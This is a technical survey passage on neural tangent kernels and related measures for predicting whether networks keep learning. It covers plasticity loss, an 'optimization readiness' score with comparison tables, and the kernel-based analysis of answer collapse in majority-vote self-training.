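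Adam changes the kernel that matters for training. Leaving aside its running average of the gradient, Adam divides the gradient by a diagonal matrix P, which contains the recent typical size of each parameter's gradient. A step then changes the parameters by −ηP⁻¹Jᵀq, and the outputs by

Δf ≈ −ηJP⁻¹Jᵀq.

With Adam, JP⁻¹Jᵀ takes the place of K. For example, suppose two examples have output gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), and their errors have been the same size. K has eigenvalues 100 and 1. P is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, so the eigenvalues of JP⁻¹Jᵀ are proportional to 10 and 1, and the condition number falls from 100 to 10. K can therefore have a high condition number even when the network trains reasonably well with Adam. JP⁻¹Jᵀ also depends on earlier labels, because P comes from the gradients of past losses.

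### Scoring designs before training

Researchers first used the kernel to make predictions about untrained networks. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) used the kernel's condition number to help choose between network designs without training them or using labels. A design with a very large condition number got a poor score.

*Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) points out that this method assumes both that the condition number reflects how easily a network trains and that networks which train easily perform well. The second assumption can be wrong, as it was for Xiao and colleagues' chaotic networks, which trained easily but failed on new images. The survey notes that architecture searches mainly need such scores to eliminate very poor designs, which is easier than finding the best one. According to Novak and colleagues, the full kernel took so much computation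 that earlier studies used the one-output shortcut, which made their scores less reliable.

### Do the correlations hold in every setting?

Predicting which trained networks will learn new tasks is harder, because networks of the same design can differ in many ways. Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested four proposed explanations for plasticity loss on 128 agents that played versions of the image-labelling game. The agents differed in their images, rewards, optimizers and random seeds. The researchers measured each agent's plasticity with the probe task and compared it with four properties of the network. They reasoned that a cause of plasticity loss should correlate with plasticity in the same way in every setting.

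None of the four properties consistently predicted plasticity loss. Larger weights correlated with greater plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 but with slightly less on MNIST. The correlation between the rank of the weight matrices and plasticity loss also changed sign between the two datasets. The sign of the correlation for activation rank and for sparsity, which reflects how many units are inactive, depended on the rewards. All the correlations were weak, and in many settings there was none.

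The test shows that none of the four properties can predict plasticity by itself in all these settings. But a change of sign doesn't prove that a property has no causal effect. For example, large weights might always slow learning, but agents with large weights might also have fewer dead units on MNIST, and the benefit of fewer dead units could outweigh the harm from large weights.

Lyle and colleagues did not include the gradient covariance matrix C in this test. Their evidence for C comes from the comparison with a random walk and from the Atari agents. For those agents, they compared heat maps with scores from the same training runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether C could have predicted the outcome beforehand.

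Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) tested the rank of G more directly in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*. They trained small networks on MNIST images with repeatedly shuffled labels and looked for pairs of networks in which a measure behaved similarly but only one network kept learning. They call one of their measures the Hessian rank, but they computed it from the Gram matrix of 100 per-example gradients, so it is the effective rank of G.

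| Measure | In both networks | Kept learning | Lost the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of G | Stayed high | Wasserstein penalty | Weight decay |
| Sharpness | Rose | Leaky ReLU, factor 0.3 | Leaky ReLU, factor 0.7 |
| Size of the weights | Grew | Leaky ReLU, factor 0.3 | Leaky ReLU, factor 0.7 |
| Length of the gradient | Fell | Wasserstein penalty | Batch normalization and weight decay |
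| Gradient length relative to weights | Fell | Linear units | Leaky ReLU, factor 0.01 |

The Wasserstein penalty limits how far the weights drift from their initial distribution. The network trained with it stayed at about 65 percent accuracy, while the network with weight decay fell to about 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes. The table shows that a high rank of G is not enough for learning, but it can't show how often a measure fails, because each row compares only two networks.

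### A kernel of high rank and a network that can't learn

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proves that the rank of the kernel can fail in the same way. Ten examples are enough to illustrate the construction. Each input is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in a different position for each example and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and all its output weights are zero. Each of the first eight examples activates its own unit, with an activation of ½, and the last two activate none.

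Because the output weights are zero, changing the hidden layer's weights has no first-order effect on the output. K therefore contains only the dot products of the activations. It has ¼ in the first eight places on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its rank is 8 out of a possible 10. Its effective rank is also 8 by both the sum-of-squares and entropy formulas.

Now suppose the targets are zero for the first eight examples, 1 for the ninth and −1 for the tenth. The network predicts zero for every example, so the errors are

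q = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1).

The remaining errors lie entirely in the two directions in which K is zero, so qᵀKq, which sets how fast a small step lowers the loss, is also zero. The first eight examples have no gradient because they have no error, and the last two have none because they activate no units. The loss therefore stays at (½ + ½)/10 = 0.1 whatever the learning rate, the minibatch or the number of steps.

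A wide network with suitable random hidden weights can remove nearly all the loss on this task in one step. Its kernel has nearly the same value in every off-diagonal entry and twice that value on the diagonal. For ten examples, the largest eigenvalue is 11 times each of the others and corresponds to an error that all the examples share. The entropy formula gives this kernel an effective rank of about 5.4, lower than the 8 for the network that can't learn.

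The sum-of-squares formula does even worse with more examples. With 200 examples, the kernel of the network that can't learn has an effective rank of 197. The random network learns the task almost at once, but its kernel has one eigenvalue 201 times as large as the others, so its effective rank is 1.

The paper also gives a two-class example in which the gradients of single examples are nonzero but sum to zero. With five examples in each class, the kernel has an effective rank of 9 out of 10, but the missing direction is the difference between the classes. Gradient descent on all the examples leaves the loss at log 2, about 0.69. A minibatch could still move the parameters, because its gradients need not cancel.

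C would reveal the problem in this case. The cosine is about 0.17 between examples of the same class and −0.33 between examples of different classes. The off-diagonal cosines have a mean of −1/9, the lowest possible for ten gradients. In the regression example, however, every gradient is zero, so C is undefined, and G is the zero matrix, which shows only that training will not change the network.

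Both examples are artificial, and the paper presents them as proof of what can go wrong rather than as models of real training. They show that a measure of the kernel can't predict learning on a particular task unless it accounts for the errors on that task.

### Optimization readiness

The paper therefore proposes a score called optimization readiness. It is the product of two factors. Gradient strength is the squared length of the training gradient divided by the loss,

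|g|² / L,

and gradient reliability is

|g|² / (expected squared length of the minibatch gradient).

Reliability is 1 if minibatch gradients have no noise and close to 0 if noise dominates. It equals 1/(1 + N/B), where N is the simplified noise scale and B is the minibatch size. This fraction also limits the best possible gain from a noisy step.

The score comes with a guarantee for one step of SGD. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance the parameters move, so that β limits the curvature. If the learning rate is half the reliability divided by β, one step removes on average at least

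readiness / (4β)

of the loss, as a fraction of its current value. For example, let the loss be 2, the squared length of the gradient 1, the noise scale 4 and the minibatch size 4. Strength and reliability are then both ½, and readiness is ¼. If β is 10 and the learning rate is 0.025, the step removes at least 0.6 percent of the loss on average. The guarantee depends on β, so a network with a higher score but much sharper curvature may still learn more slowly.

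The researchers tested the score in their experiments on slowly changing regression and on MNIST images with rearranged pixels. These experiments measured how fast a network learned by the fraction of the loss it removed in its first steps on a new task. The researchers saved a copy of each network every five tasks. For every pair of copies, they checked whether a measure was higher for the copy that learned faster, which would happen half the time by chance.

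They also tested the MNIST copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that the networks had not trained on, again with rearranged pixels.

| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | MNIST, 1 step | MNIST, 100 steps | Fashion-MNIST, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.899 | 0.971 |
| Rank of K | 0.765 | 0.779 | – | – | – |
| Rank of the Hessian | 0.734 | 0.746 | – | – | – |
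| Rank of G | – | – | 0.821 | 0.717 | 0.852 |
| Effective rank of activations | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.889 |
| Share of active units | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.346 | 0.391 | 0.534 |

Readiness was the best predictor in every column. The share of active units was a poor predictor on MNIST, where copies with more active units usually learned more slowly. This relation reversed on the regression task, and Lyle and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their agents.

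A measurement that uses the labels doesn't necessarily predict well. The rank of G depends on the errors, and so on the labels, but it ordered the MNIST copies less accurately than the rank of the activations, which is computed without the labels. The rank of G can be the same whether the gradients reinforce each other or cancel, as with (−5, 1) and (5, 1). The length of the mean gradient depends directly on whether they reinforce or cancel.

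The single-step results are less impressive than they look, because any score that contains gradient strength, |g|²/L, should rank networks well after one step. With a small learning rate η, one step removes a fraction of about η|g|²/L of the loss. On Fashion-MNIST, gradient strength alone had an accuracy of 0.969 and the squared length of the gradient had 0.965, so the complete score added very little. The results after 100 steps are better evidence, although 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 is still a short run.

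The full measurement also takes a lot of computation compared with training the network on the task to see whether it learns. It used all 10,000 examples to compute the gradient, the same number the study used in 2,500 training steps with minibatches of four. On the regression task, a version with only ten examples still did better than all the other measures. On MNIST, readiness was less accurate with smaller samples, and in some cases it did worse than the rank of activations computed from the full data. Every version needs labels from the new task, so none can measure a network's readiness before the task arrives.

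These networks were very small. The regression network had two hidden layers of five units each, and the MNIST network had three layers of 100. The MNIST tests did not include the kernel's rank because that network has several outputs, so the comparison between readiness and the kernel's rank comes entirely from the regression network.

### Noise and changing curvature

Baveja and colleagues also use the gradient and its noise, but they add a measure of how erratically the curvature changes. They start from the condition for an average step of SGD to lower the loss. If the curvature is at most S and the noise is large, the learning rate must be below about

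(2/S) × B/N.

When N rises above B, this limit shrinks, and steps that were previously safe can raise the loss.

The curvature measure uses the sharpness, which Baveja and colleagues adjust for Adam by multiplying it by a single typical step size. This approximation works best when Adam's step sizes are similar across parameters. An exact adjustment would rescale the Hessian separately for each parameter, as P rescales the kernel. They define volatility, V, as the squared difference between the current adjusted sharpness and its recent average, divided by that average. If the average is 10 and the current value is 30, V is 40.

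They then combine the two measures into a threshold for the step size in each layer, which is roughly

B / (N + V).

With a minibatch of 256 and a noise scale of 512, the threshold is 0.5 if the curvature is steady. A volatility of 512 would halve the threshold. The prediction of trouble is the fraction of steps in which at least one layer exceeds its threshold.

On the shuffled MNIST labels, this combined threshold predicted falls in accuracy better than noise or volatility alone. With weight decay, volatility began to rise before accuracy fell. But the researchers rescaled the predicted curve to match the range of the actual accuracies, so the method predicts when accuracy will change but not how far it will fall. The threshold also leaves out the factor 2/S that appears in the derivation, so its value isn't a true limit on the step size.

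The researchers also tested the threshold by using it to adjust each layer's learning rate. They lowered the rate whenever the layer's steps came too close to the threshold, and sometimes raised it when the steps were well below. With weight decay, performance fell to chance level over the 40 tasks under ordinary training, but kept improving with this adjustment. The adjustment also helped networks with the Wasserstein penalty and networks with CReLU units, which pass on both the positive and the negative part of their input.

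This is evidence that step size contributed to the failures, but it is weaker evidence for the combined threshold, because the researchers did not compare the threshold with an ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate at fixed times. For CReLU networks, either noise or volatility alone eventually gave higher accuracy than both together. All the runs used one small fully connected design and three random seeds.

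### Predicting collapse from the kernel

Training can also fail by moving quickly in the wrong direction. Researchers can train a language model on problems without known answers by sampling several of its answers to each problem and rewarding the most common one. This often helps at first, but later the model may give the same answer to every problem. The reward then reaches its maximum while accuracy falls. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines why this collapse depends on the number of problems. In earlier experiments that Ding cites, training was stable with up to 128 problems but failed consistently with 512 or more.

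Ding's explanation uses three numbers from the kernel. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, and the model's output is positive for one and negative for the other.

- The shared part, u, is the average off-diagonal entry of K. It measures how far a step on one problem pushes the other problems towards the same answer.
- The aligned part, s, is the same average after reversing the sign of Kᵢⱼ whenever the model currently gives different answers to problems i and j. It measures how far greater confidence on one problem increases confidence in the current answers to the others.
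- The separate part, d, is the average diagonal entry minus u and s.

For n problems, the total growth of a small shared bias is approximately

Λ = cnu / (d + ns),

where c is larger when the model is less certain of its initial answers. The number of problems matters because the parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/n of the training signal, while shared parameters receive a signal from every problem. With more problems, a shared bias therefore has longer to grow before the model becomes confident in its separate answers.

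In simulations of a simple model, collapse became likely when Λ exceeded about 2.64. With d = 1, u = 0.01, s = 0 and c = 0.514, the formula predicts that Λ reaches this threshold at about 514 problems. In the simulations, half the runs collapsed at about 536. Raising s to 0.001 would roughly double the predicted limit, to about 1,060. If s were 0.002, Λ could not exceed 2.57 for any number of problems. This is below the threshold, so the theory predicts no collapse.

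Ding then tested the theory on a small transformer that compares the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. One version's kernel had almost no shared part, because the network's design cancelled any change that affected all outputs equally. This version didn't collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a bias parameter that restored a strong shared part, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The bias hardly changed the other parts of the initial kernel, so this is unusually direct evidence that one part of the kernel can cause a failure.

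The predictions were less successful. For each network, Ding put the three numbers from the initial kernel and the network's initial outputs into the simulation, then predicted whether most runs would collapse. The prediction was right in 71 percent of 154 cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 percent. The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run about 87 percent of the time, though much of this success came from recognizing the networks with no shared part. It also underestimated how often runs collapse, predicting 46 percent on average when 71 percent did.

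The predictions were wrong partly because the kernel changed during training. In one network, the aligned part fell from 0.42 to 0.07 relative to the separate part within the first pass through the data, while the shared part only halved, so the network lost most of its protection against collapse. In another, the diagonal entries grew by a factor of up to 245, so the learning rate was no longer small enough for the theory to apply.

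Changes in the kernel can't explain every wrong prediction. One network started out so confident that c was almost zero, and the theory predicted almost no growth in a shared bias. It still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although its kernel changed relatively little. Ding suggests that the three numbers may leave out other directions in which many answers change together, or that a chance imbalance in the initial answers may matter when there are few problems.

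These other directions matter, as an attempted remedy showed. Ding added a reward for giving the two answers equally often, which prevented the network from giving the same answer to every problem. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that divided the problems about evenly between the two answers. Its initial kernel had several large eigenvalues besides the one for a shared bias, and the reward did not limit growth in those directions. Ding did not test pretrained language models, which may have many more such directions.
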